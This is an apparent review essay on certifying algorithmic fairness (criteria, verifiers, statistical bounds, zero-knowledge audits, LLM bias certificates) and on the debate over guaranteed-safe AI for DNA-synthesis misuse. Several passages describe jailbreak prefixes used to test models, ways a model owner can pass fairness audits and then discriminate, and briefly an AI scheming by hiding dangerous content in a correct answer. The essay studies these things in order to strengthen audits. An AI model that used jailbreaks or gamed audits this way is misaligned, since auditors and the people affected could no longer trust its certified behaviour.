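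*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) calculates how much flexibility a tolerance allows under another set of criteria: equal accuracy, FPR and FNR across groups. If base rates differ, all three can be exactly equal across groups only if the FPR equals the FNR. Few banks would want the two error rates to be equal, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer. If each measure may differ between groups by up to γ, the gap between the FPR and FNR can be as large as 2γ divided by the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of five points and base rates of 50% and 20%, the gap can reach 33 points.

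Another reply is to choose the criterion by how the decision affects people. Chouldechova considers a court that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the rates in the table and a gap of 24 months, members of group *a* who would not reoffend would serve about three months longer on average than those in the other group. This is a good reason to prefer equal error rates in sentencing, and in some cases Chouldechova would accept unequal PPVs to get them.

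Other uses call for other criteria. If a high-risk rating leads to extra support instead of a longer sentence, missing someone who needs it is the more serious mistake. Employers and universities may want demographic parity, or the law may require it. Calibration matters most when a person uses the score to make the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if a score of 30% meant a higher risk in one group than in another, that person would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

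### Records that are biased themselves

All the group criteria except demographic parity compare decisions with outcomes, and the recorded outcomes may be wrong. COMPAS's records show only who was caught, and many offenders never are. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 40% and 20%. A score perfectly calibrated to these records will rate the first group as twice as risky on average, even though both reoffend at the same rate. A proof that the score is calibrated to the records would still be valid, and more data of the same kind would reproduce the error.

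An accurate record can also reflect an injustice. Kusner and colleagues describe people who default because prejudiced employers would not hire them. Hardt and colleagues think a program that predicts exactly who will default can hardly be discriminatory. Kusner and colleagues disagree, because such a program passes the employers' prejudice on to the borrowers. They want the bank to predict from traits that ethnicity does not affect, which also removes the conflict over unequal base rates, at least within their model. The bank would then knowingly ignore some real risk of default, and it would have to trust a causal model that data alone usually cannot confirm.

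Statistics cannot settle this disagreement. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce exactly the same figures for groups, decisions and outcomes, so no test based only on those figures can tell them apart.

### Who chooses the groups and the criterion

Every formula above assumes that the protected groups have already been chosen. Kusner and colleagues say so explicitly, and add that if a person's race is protected, her mother's race normally should be too. A program can also treat women and ethnic minorities fairly on average and still mistreat women from one minority. Two sexes, six ethnicities, five age bands, eight religions and disability status make 960 combinations. A sample of 10,000 applicants would contain, on average, about ten people from each, far too few to detect most differences.

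Someone also has to supply the rest of the specification. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the measure of similarity or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) warns that defining this measure is not simple for policymakers. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) says that counterfactual fairness requires someone to decide first which imagined worlds to compare. For example, a woman's male counterpart could have gone to the same school as she did, or to the school her parents would have chosen for a son.

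These are value judgements, and a verifier works equally well with any answer. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a criterion, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. *Towards Responsible AI* observes that people also disagree about who has the authority to define trustworthy AI, and that some of those who try to define it have their own interests to serve. A bank that chooses its own criterion, for example, can pick one that its program already meets.

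### A model with no single decision

All five criteria assume that we know what decision is being made and what kind of person it is about, but a general-purpose language model may draft a complaint, explain a diagnosis and write a story within an hour. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) concludes that none of the standard criteria can be applied to such a model.

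Unawareness fails because the training text is full of information about people's groups. For example, a sentence might say that Alice's childhood in Portugal made it easy for her to travel in South America. If a developer replaces "Portugal" with "a country", the reader can no longer infer that she went to Brazil. Language models can also often guess users' age, sex or location from how they write, even when users do not mention them.

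Demographic parity and equalized odds need a defined population, and equalized odds also needs a correct outcome, but a request to polish an email has neither. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity that works for every use, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model of every situation. The attributes a model should ignore also vary by use. It should disregard sex when it assesses a loan, but a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew criticism for inaccurately showing soldiers and politicians of varied race and sex in historical settings where nearly all of them had been white men, though the same variety might be welcome in a picture of a modern office.

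A criterion can also become trivial to satisfy. Fairness in search has often meant that comparable websites get comparable exposure. A chatbot that explains how to roast coffee without sending anyone to the sites it learned from meets this criterion, because none of those sites gets any exposure.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not mathematical and that new definitions might avoid the problem. The argument is stronger against a single certificate that a model is fair in general than against a certificate for one use. When an employer has a language model sort CVs into "interview" and "reject", for example, there is again a decision, a population and, for the people hired, an outcome.

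A specification for one use can take a form like this:

| *E*[*m*(reply to *x*)] − *E*[*m*(reply to *x*′)] | ≤ ε, for every pair (*x*, *x*′) in a stated set

Suppose people ask a chatbot what salary to request. The prompts *x* and *x*′ are identical except that one user mentions being a woman and the other a man. The measurement *m* is the salary in the reply, *E* is its average over the model's random choices, and the tolerance ε might be £200. The formula is precise enough for a proof, but someone still has to choose the pairs, the measurement and the tolerance.

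Each choice leaves gaps. Anthis and colleagues criticise tests that merely alter the prompt, because a person from another group would differ in more than wording and might have a different job history and ask a different question. A test that measures only salary recommendations would miss other differences, so the chatbot could recommend equal salaries but encourage only the men to negotiate. Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem implies that measuring tone, length and refusal rate as well would still leave some differences unchecked. Popular bias benchmarks have the same limitation, and Anthis and colleagues say that a good result on them does not amount to fairness.

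They recommend evaluating models separately for each real use, with the people affected, and suggest that AI systems could help write and grade the tests. A model used as a grader can judge things that no formula captures, such as whether a reply is condescending. But the grader may be biased too, and a proof that replies satisfy it would be only as reliable as the grader's judgement.

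## Certificates of fairness and what they cover

Suppose the bank and its regulator settle on demographic parity with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, so the program's refusal rates for the two groups may differ by at most 5 points. They now need a verifier, and the right kind depends on the program's size and what they know about the applicants.

### Proofs against a model of the population

A refusal rate depends on the applicants as well as on the program, so a proof about it needs a description of both. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) proposed proving that a program is fair in the way programmers already prove that code never divides by zero. The paper's verifier takes the decision program and a population model, which gives the probability of every combination of group, income, debts and other attributes. It then tries to prove or disprove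 that the program is fair to people drawn from that model.

*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) introduced FairSquare, a tool that does this for the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates among qualified applicants. An automated solver looks for boxes of applicants who all get the same decision, such as everyone in group *a* with an income between £30,000 and £40,000 and debts below £5,000. FairSquare uses the population model to calculate the share of the population in each box, then adds up the shares.

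After some rounds, the boxes might show that the program accepts at least 52% of group *a* and refuses at least 40%. The other 8% is unsettled, so the acceptance rate is between 52% and 60%. If the rate for group *b* is between 66% and 70%, the ratio of *a*'s rate to *b*'s is between 0.74 and 0.91. A required ratio of 0.8 falls within that range, so the search continues. Once the ranges have narrowed to 56–57% and 67–68%, the ratio is at least 0.82, which proves that the program meets the requirement.

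*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) describes VeriFair, which draws simulated applicants from the population model and runs the program on them until it has enough results to decide whether the program is fair. VeriFair can give a wrong answer, with a small probability that the user chooses, whereas FairSquare never does. To sample a small group, VeriFair draws from the whole population and discards everyone outside the group, which means discarding about 99 draws in 100 for a group that makes up 1% of the population. This takes computing time but no extra data, because the applicants are simulated.

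Both tools depend on the population model. If the model gives the two groups the same incomes but their real incomes differ, the proof is valid only for the modeled population.

### Changing one applicant's group

Some certificates need no population model. To prove that an applicant's recorded ethnicity never changes the decision, a verifier can join two copies of the network and give them identical inputs except for ethnicity. It then uses bound propagation and case-splitting, as for other properties, to bound the difference between the two outputs. Unless it runs out of time, the verifier either completes the proof or finds a pair of applicants who differ only in ethnicity and get different decisions.

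This requirement is stricter than it looks, because if ethnicity shifts the score even slightly near the threshold, it will usually change the decision for some conceivable applicant. A network will therefore rarely pass for all applicants unless ethnicity has no effect near the threshold, which the bank could achieve by deleting ethnicity from the inputs. Even then, the certificate has the same weakness as fairness through unawareness.

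*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a less demanding kind of certificate, which covers one applicant at a time. Each customer's certificate gives a lower bound on a measure of individual fairness, roughly how much another applicant could differ from her and still be sure of the same decision. The bank can produce these certificates only as customers apply, so nobody has a guarantee before the program goes into use. The certificates also don't limit the gap between groups, since a program can treat near-identical people alike and still refuse most of one group.

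### A bound from real applicants

If nobody trusts a population model, the bank can test the program on real people whose records it kept out of training. Suppose it has 5,000 such people from each group, drawn at random, and the program refuses 33% of one group and 30% of the other. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the rate in a sample of *n* independent people is likely to be from the true rate:

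P( |observed rate − true rate| ≥ *t* ) ≤ 2 × e^(−2*nt*²)

If the right-hand side is 2.5% and *n* = 5,000, *t* is about 0.021. Each observed rate is therefore within 2.1 percentage points of the true rate with 97.5% confidence, and both are within that margin with at least 95% confidence. In that case, the true gap is at most 3 + 2.1 + 2.1, or about 7.2 points.

This bound holds for any program and any population, but it is loose. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the gap gives a tighter upper limit of 5.7 points, because the two rates are unlikely to have their largest errors in opposite directions at once. Both strict bounds exceed the tolerance of 5 points. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.8 points and an upper limit of 4.8, but it isn't strictly a proof. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. With separate bounds for the two rates, the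 bank would need about 22,000 people from each group to certify that the gap is at most 5 points when the observed gap is 3.

Philip Thomas and colleagues built such a test into the learning algorithm in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). The user supplies data, a definition of unfairness, a tolerance and an acceptable probability of error. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a program that looks accurate and fair, and the rest to calculate an upper bound on its unfairness. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a program. In the example above, a bank would get a program if its tolerance were 8 points, but not if it were 5.

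The refusal protects people only if the developer accepts it. An unfair program can have up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so a developer who tries 20 unfair programs, each on fresh data, can have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Reusing the same data can be worse, because the developer learns which programs happen to pass on that data.

### When the bound stops holding

The 7.2-point bound applies to the population from which the bank drew its sample. Suppose the program refuses 10% of applicants with steady jobs and 40% of those with irregular work, whatever their group. If 20% of group *a* and 10% of group *b* have irregular work, the refusal rates are 16% and 13%. Then a recession raises the shares with irregular work to 50% and 15%. The refusal rates become 25% and 14.5%, and the gap grows from 3 points to 10.5, which exceeds the certified bound even though the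 program hasn't changed.

An auditor can allow for some distribution shift in advance. If at most 2% of each group moves from one kind of applicant to another, each refusal rate changes by at most 2 points, so the bound on the gap between them rises from 7.2 to 11.2 points. But someone has to choose the 2%, and the real shift may be larger, as in the recession example, where 30% of group *a* moved.

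The certificate also covers only the groups the bank compared. Suppose the program refuses 20% of majority men, 40% of majority women, 40% of minority men and 20% of minority women, and the four groups are the same size. The refusal rate is then 30% for men, women, the majority and the minority. Separate certificates for sex and ethnicity would both show a gap of zero, although the program refuses majority women and minority men twice as often as everyone else.

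If the bank tests every combination of sex, ethnicity and other traits, it soon has too little data for each. With only about ten people in each of the 960 combinations, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 47 percentage points for each rate, even without allowing for the number of comparisons. To estimate all 960 rates to within 2.1 points at once, with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 12,000 people from each combination, or 11.6 million in total. If the bank doesn't record disability, it can't test for bias against disabled applicants with a sample of any size.

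### Watching and correcting decisions in use

A monitor counts the decisions as the bank makes them and updates the bound. It can detect distribution shift, but only slowly. If the gap has risen to 10.5 points, the monitor needs about 2,900 decisions per group to show with 95% confidence that the gap exceeds 5 points. With 100 applicants a week from each group, this takes 29 weeks. Testing for a violation every week requires even more data, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

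A shield acts sooner, by changing some decisions before they take effect. *Towards Responsible AI* introduces shields that enforce a limit on the gap over a fixed number of decisions, or repeatedly over successive periods. They time their interventions so that the limit always holds and the penalty for changing decisions is as low as possible.

Suppose a shield must keep the gap within 10 points for a batch of 20 applicants, ten from each group. The program has refused four of the ten in group *a* and two of the first nine in group *b*. It wants to accept the last applicant, who belongs to group *b*, but that would make the refusal rates 40% and 20%, so the shield has to refuse him. He loses the loan because he came last, and someone with the same application might have got one earlier. A shield that plans ahead could have avoided this by accepting a borderline applicant from group *a*.

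Small groups are also a problem. If only one member of group *b* applies, that group's refusal rate will be either 0% or 100%. To keep the gap between the groups within 10 points, the shield may then have to accept or refuse almost everyone in the other group.

Enforcing the limit in each batch doesn't enforce it over a longer period, as these two batches show:

| | Group *a* refused | Group *b* refused | Gap |
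|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0 points |
| Second batch | 5 of 10 (50%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 0 points |
| Both together | 14 of 100 (14%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | 32 points |

*Towards Responsible AI* gives a counterexample to this simple approach and develops a second method that adjusts the shield from one period to the next.

### Certificates for language models

*Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes bounding the probability of bias over a random set of prompts. Exact verifiers cannot handle large language models, and the paper argues that checking fairness for every prompt is futile because a few prompts will always produce a biased answer. It also argues that randomized smoothing requires too much computation.

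*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, the published version (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), applies this to prompts that differ only in the group they mention. A tester puts the same random prefix before each prompt, collects the model's answers and uses a detector to check them for bias. The prefixes are random strings, mixtures of jailbreaks (text written to get past a model's safeguards) or slightly altered numerical representations of jailbreaks. Chaudhary and colleagues obtained informative bounds for leading models of the time and found these models vulnerable to prefixes that take little computation to generate.

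The Clopper–Pearson method is a standard way to calculate an exact confidence interval for a proportion. If the detector finds bias in 30 of 1,000 random trials, the method gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0% to 4.3% for the true rate. If the detector finds none, the interval is 0 to 0.37%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which studies harmful answers in general, points out that the lower limit stays at zero until a harmful sample appears.

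The certificate is valid only for the chosen distribution of prompts and for bias that the detector recognises. *Lumos* (2025) offers a language for specifying these distributions precisely, with examples for counterfactual bias, privacy and medical questions. This clarifies what a certificate covers, but testers still have to decide which prompts resemble real use.

Differences between paired answers may also have little to do with the demographic group. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises benchmarks for assuming that the demographic attribute causes any such difference, and proposes a comparison with neutral paraphrases. If changing "he" to "she" alters 8% of answers and a neutral paraphrase alters 7%, most of the 8% probably comes from the model's general sensitivity to wording. A certificate that counted every change as bias would greatly overstate the problem.

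Bounds on averages can need a great deal of data. Suppose replies can range from £20,000 to £80,000 and the observed averages for men and women are equal. Checking the £200 tolerance for salary advice with Hoeffding's inequality then takes about 790,000 replies to each prompt in a single pair. Bounds that account for how much replies vary need far fewer if most replies are within a few thousand pounds of each other.

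*COFT* (2026) changes how the model writes its answer instead of measuring the finished text. At each step, the method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy that hides the protected attribute, blends the two sets of predictions, and keeps only candidate words or word fragments that pass a statistical test under both. It doesn't require retraining. In tests on recent open-weight models, it reduced measured bias but made them slightly slower.

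COFT's guarantee applies to one step at a time. If each step may fail with 5% probability, it guarantees little about a 200-step answer as a whole. To be 95% sure of the whole answer without further assumptions, a developer would need a failure probability of at most 1 in 4,000 per step. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the prompts used for calibration and the later ones could swap places without changing any probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, though *COFT* claims some robustness to mild shifts.

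### Proving fairness without showing the model

None of these certificates helps if the bank shows the auditor a fair program and runs another. The auditor could demand the program itself, but banks often want to keep their programs secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Banks can use such proofs in three steps:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model, a kind of sealed envelope that hides the contents but prevents the bank from swapping them later.
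2. It proves to the auditor that the sealed model meets the fairness criterion on a set of test data.
3. With each later decision, it proves to the customer that the sealed model made it.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, a system of this kind that works with any model whose output is a score. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the bank has to prove every calculation the model makes on the test data. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by proving a fairness score calculated from the model's parameters and a few statistics about the population. The table gives the sizes and times that paper reports for FairZK and earlier systems, including zkLLM, which proves single answers from a language model.

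| System | What the owner proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Individual fairness for one customer | 130 | Several minutes |
| OATH | A limit on the gap between groups | 62,000 | About four days (estimated) |
| FairZK | A fairness score | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM | That the model gave one particular answer | 13 billion | 15 minutes |

At 15 minutes per answer, testing a language model on 10,000 applicants one after another would take 104 days. FairZK is much faster, and Zhang and colleagues ran it on a laptop, but its proof establishes much less than the name "fairness score" suggests. For a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input *i* by a weight *w*ᵢ and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, the score is

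¼ × | Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ | + ½ × Σ |*w*ᵢ|*r*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for input *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the largest distance between any person's value and their own group's average. The score is an upper bound on the gap between the groups' average outputs. With a single input, a weight of 2, *d* = 0.1 and *r* = 1, the score is 1.05, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

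All 18 models that Zhang and colleagues tested had scores above 1. One neural network had a true gap of 0.7 points but a score of 54.79. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds are loose and suggest comparing a model's score with those of public models of the same design. In their results, fairer models of the same design had lower scores.

A dishonest owner could defeat this comparison by dividing all the weights of a logistic regression by 100. This would divide its score by 100, but every total would keep its sign, so a bank that refuses applicants whose output is above one half would make the same decisions. The least fair logistic regression for one of the datasets had a gap of 19 points and a score of 10.32. Dividing its weights would lower the score to about 0.10, below that of any model in the study, but leave the 19-point gap unchanged. The formula would still be correct because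 it limits the gap between average outputs, which the division shrinks, rather than the gap between refusal rates.

### Audit data the owner has seen

A correct proof of the gap on real test data can also mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an owner who sees the audit data before committing to a model can pass the test and discriminate afterwards.

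The owner builds a false set of training data. They label each person in the audit data at random, so the two sexes have similar refusal rates. For each of these people, they add invented people who differ slightly in one respect, and label them only by sex. A decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of simple questions, then learns to reproduce the random labels for people in the audit data and to decide by sex for nearly everyone else. In experiments on three public datasets, the gap in refusal rates between the sexes was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 100 percentage points on other people.

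Requiring a proof of correct training doesn't help, because the owner trains the tree correctly and cheats only in the data. Luck and colleagues also show that the owner can defeat a common statistical comparison of the training and audit data by adding copies of the audit data until the averages match. An accuracy test would catch the version with random labels, but an owner who knows the right answers could choose labels that pass both tests.

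Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable, some only if the audit uses public data. In one, P2NIA, the owner supplies both the audit data and the model's answers, with no proof that the answers came from the model. The researchers stress that the cryptography in these systems is sound. The proofs are true of the audit data but don't show how the model treats people outside that data.

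Their remedy is to have the owner commit to the model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample. The owner then proves the result on that sample, which is now independent of the model, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. In their version for accuracy, with 10,000 fresh people, the auditor accepts an observed error rate of up to 2 percentage points above the limit. A model whose true error rate is more than 4 percentage points above the limit then has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. They derive a similar result for demographic parity. However, an auditor who has shown the owner a sample cannot safely reuse it for the next model.

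As a second safeguard, OATH lets the auditor check the gap among the customers who actually apply, which reveals distribution shift as well as cheating. But OATH assumes that the bank, its customers and the auditor do not collude. A bank that could get people to submit invented applications might reduce the measured gap.

Even with fresh samples and a proof for every decision, the certificate covers only what the model does. A loan officer can still overrule the model more often for one group, or the bank can advertise its loans only in districts where few members of that group live.

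## Modelling the harm that misuse would do

A developer who wants to prove that nobody can use a system to cause harm has to model what other people might do with its outputs, whereas a fairness certificate concerns decisions that a bank makes and records itself.

DNA synthesis is the standard example in this debate. A synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence of letters that a researcher enters, and laboratories use the DNA to develop vaccines and drugs. The same machine could make part of a dangerous virus.

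### What a request does not reveal

The gene for a protein on a virus's surface is an example of dual use, because it can be the basis of a vaccine but is also part of the virus. An explanation of how a toxin works is also dual use, since it helps a doctor treat a patient and might help a poisoner choose a method.

Suppose 10,000 people send a chatbot the same question about a toxin, and ten of them want to poison someone. Answering would help all ten, but refusing would turn away 9,990 people with good reasons to ask. Better analysis of the question can't separate the two groups, because they typed the same words.

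Information about the person asking can help. If a check on identity and employer lets through 95% of honest people and 20% of poisoners, about 9,490 honest people and two poisoners get an answer. This is a great improvement but not a guarantee, and a poisoner who knows about the check can borrow someone else's account.

If the world model lists poisoning without giving it a probability, the verifier will block the answer for everyone. If it assigns a probability, someone has to estimate what share of the people asking are poisoners, and that share may rise once people learn that the chatbot answers such questions.

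The harm also depends on what the recipient does next. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot reply that might serve as disinformation. The recipient could post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose beliefs to model. Checking that the reply is true would not be enough, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

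Dalrymple and colleagues consider a different rule, under which an AI never gives advice that it believes to be harmful. They point out that the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system. Even with such a method, the rule would allow the chatbot to help a poisoner it mistook for a pharmacist.

A more promising approach is to write the specification for a point where fewer things can happen. For example, engineers can define a collision precisely but have no formal definition of what it means for a car's camera system to recognise a pedestrian. Similarly, a rule about which molecules may leave a synthesis machine is easier to write than one about everything a chatbot may say about biology. However, the narrower rule would not stop the poisoner, who doesn't need the machine.

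### Three rules for a synthesis machine

DNA screening is one of the eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. Under their specification, the machine must reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health, and accept sequences with potential applications that benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, an AI system checks whether the risk of harmful applications stays below a "conservatively specified bound".

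Taken literally, the specification contradicts itself for dual-use sequences. The gene for the virus's surface protein has both harmful and beneficial applications, so the machine would have to both reject and accept it. The bound on risk removes the contradiction, but someone still has to decide how much useful research to give up in order to lower that bound.

Other specifications are possible, and they differ greatly in how much biology the proof has to contain.

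| Rule for each sequence | What a proof needs | What the rule misses | What it blocks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to humans | A definition of harm and a model of every way the sequence could affect people | Damage to crops and livestock | Nearly everything, since few sequences are provably harmless |
| Not on a list of known pathogens | The list and an exact test for a match | Dangerous sequences that nobody has listed | Legitimate work on listed pathogens |
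| Predicted risk below a threshold | A predictive model with a proven limit on its errors, and assumptions about who orders DNA and why | Dangerous sequences that those errors or assumptions make look safe | Useful sequences whose risk the model cannot rule out |

The rule based on a list is by far the easiest to verify. It concerns only the machine's inputs and outputs, so the proof needs no model of the human body, and a program can apply it by comparing strings of letters. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" as an easy early goal. Experts have to do the difficult biology when they compile the list, and they can get it wrong. Laboratories that study listed pathogens would also need exemptions, and whoever grants these has to judge the laboratories' intentions.

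A threshold can cover sequences nobody has listed, but it has to be very low. If the limit is one in a million per sequence and customers order five million sequences a year, the rule permits up to five harmful sequences a year on average. Reducing this to one per century would require a limit of one in 500 million. No biological model comes close to supporting a proof that a sequence meets that limit.

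The threshold is also a proxy for harm, so Goodhart's law applies. Someone who can query the predictive model may search for sequences that it rates as safe, and the model's errors will be much more common among the sequences found this way than among ordinary orders. The proof has to limit the model's error for each sequence, because such a search could still succeed when the average error is low.

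Present practice resembles the rule based on a list. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Much of this screening is voluntary, and the rules vary by country. Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves. Omohundro is right, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), that no company offers a proof that its product cannot do harm. His claim that today's machines let anybody synthesise anything is too strong for the industry as a whole.

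### The critics' case

Dickson's critique sets out five limitations that he expects to hold in the near term:

- Proofs will not give strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. At best they will cover rough approximations of it over short periods.
- Proofs will not cover threats that are hard to model formally, which include most or all of the serious ones.
- The detailed measurements that such models need as a starting point will not be available.
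- AI will not help much with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which would be too late.
- Anyone who relies on a proof about a physical system will need intensive and continuous inspections to confirm that the proof describes that system.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds shares the doubts about modelling and adds that even a small language model is far too big for verification tools. His opponents concede this. Omohundro says proofs about transformers are unlikely to be practical, and Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replies that her side seeks guarantees about a formal world model and does not need them for the large AI model. The dispute is therefore mostly about what world models can contain.

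### How much biology a proof needs

Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell with two billion atoms. They chose an unusually simple cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would mean simulating nearly 10¹⁸ times as many minutes of cell life, before counting the interactions between cells.

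The simulation would also need data on the body's state at the start. In 2024, a team at Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. People had checked only a few per cent of the cells for errors. One of the researchers thought a map of a whole brain was unlikely within the next few decades.

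Ammann replies that safety doesn't require precise predictions. A model can be correct without being exact, for example if it only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, covers every outcome that can really happen and perhaps others too. If none of these outcomes is harmful, the real one won't be either. The modeller needs limits on the starting conditions rather than a complete measurement of them.

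To assess a virus, she proposes checking every protein its genes encode against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. Each check would model a patch of cell surface with a radius of about 100 nanometres. Checking 30 viral proteins against 5,000 human ones would mean modelling 150,000 pairs, a manageable number, and would not require simulating a brain.

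This is a good answer to Dickson's claim about whole bodies, but the check misses many kinds of harm. A toxin can hurt people without infecting them, and a disease of wheat can cause a famine. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter human cells to work. Ammann acknowledges this drawback. She also says that the larger defence she builds on this check, which includes a store of antibodies against each threat, is beyond current capabilities.

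It is also unclear whether anyone can prove a useful limit for even one pair of proteins. Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs of safety for DNA require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He notes that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and only recently discovered one group of RNA structures in the gut. An overapproximation can allow for an unknown quantity by covering its whole range, but it can't easily allow for an undiscovered mechanism unless it is so conservative that it blocks almost everything.

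In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. A vacuous approximation allows so many outcomes that the verifier can never certify anything useful. He may be too pessimistic about some fields, since engineers already work with cautious limits on loads and temperatures. But for DNA, neither side can point to a working example, and only laboratory research can show whether useful limits exist.

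The laws of physics matter less to this disagreement than both sides imply. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, and Omohundro extends this to everything in ordinary human experience. Even if they are right, using those laws to calculate what a virus does is still difficult, and Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense amount of computation required as a main challenge. Scientists usually work with simplified models instead, so a proof also has to show that the simplification left out nothing dangerous.

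### When a wrong model can be corrected

Self-driving cars are Dickson's main evidence that proofs can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Companies have spent heavily on them and use formal methods for parts of their software, yet no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash. The sensors are noisy, and the modeller may not know how many people and vehicles are nearby, let alone what they will do.

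Ammann offers several defences for systems of this kind. One is that a model can describe behaviour at a coarser level, as Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot illustrates. Its designers trained it in a simulation that approximated the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, though its error had no certified limit. A monitor could detect when the ball departed from the prediction and hand control to a backup.

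The backup also shortens the proof, because the verifier only has to show, step by step, that the car will remain in a state from which a simpler and more cautious controller can bring it to safety. It doesn't have to show that an advanced controller will be safe for the whole journey. Guarantees over very short periods may then be enough, which weakens one of Dickson's objections.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitors but says they would be pointless if there were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, which the monitor checks, so his remark is fair only against someone who promises safety without conditions.

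These defences work much less well against misuse. The first sign of an error in a DNA screening model might be an outbreak, whereas a monitor detects a stray table-tennis ball within a fraction of a second. A backup controller can stop a car, but nothing can take back DNA that has reached a customer or an answer that a poisoner has read. The verifier would have to cover everything that might happen after the DNA or the answer is released, when the model is least reliable.

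Ammann also discusses an AI that hides something dangerous inside a correct answer. If the verifier proves that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or withhold it, so it has almost no room to hide anything. This protects users against a scheming AI, but it doesn't stop a malicious user, who wants the correct answer.

### Whether AI can supply the missing models

Many supporters expect AI to do most of the modelling. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but expects much less help with models and specifications. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that performs like a human expert. He argues that human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological models and brain maps, and that adding many more of the same quality might not bring a breakthrough soon.

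Ammann replies that AI can already help people write formal models, much as it helps programmers write code. It can suggest missing parts and point out surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. She wants human experts to audit the result, since a model written entirely by AI might contain errors or deliberate traps. As evidence of progress, she cites a benchmark of mathematical proofs on which AI systems' scores rose from 26% to 63% in a year.

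That evidence supports the part of her case that Dickson had already accepted. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since he wrote, which makes certified software more realistic. But a proof can't show what an unstudied piece of RNA does; that requires experiments. Dickson's forecast that decisive help will arrive only with superintelligence is still speculative, because AI can also speed up experiments, and he doesn't estimate how much that would help.

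Hatfield-Dodds doubts a related plan to build AI only as a tool that solves well-defined problems. He expects ordinary machine learning to outperform such tools at many tasks. He also thinks the restriction is unstable, because a user can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat. Omohundro responds that this is why the infrastructure around the AI must demand proofs before it acts. The distinction between a tool and an agent matters less for misuse, since the person who misuses a tool supplies the goal.

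Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't. Ammann sees an advantage in a formal world model because people can inspect its assumptions. Both can be right about DNA, since a formal model would show exactly what its builders assumed about proteins, but experts would still have to decide whether to believe it.

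Dickson's point about inspections is separate from the question of modelling. Ammann's answer relies on cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware, engineering measures that don't depend on any theory of harm.

### What the proposals promised

Some of the disagreement is about what the papers propose. David Manheim, who has published research on Goodhart's law, objects that Dickson attacks a proposal nobody made. He agrees that simulating whole bodies would be impossible, but says the proposal was to check narrower questions, and quotes the passage about synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

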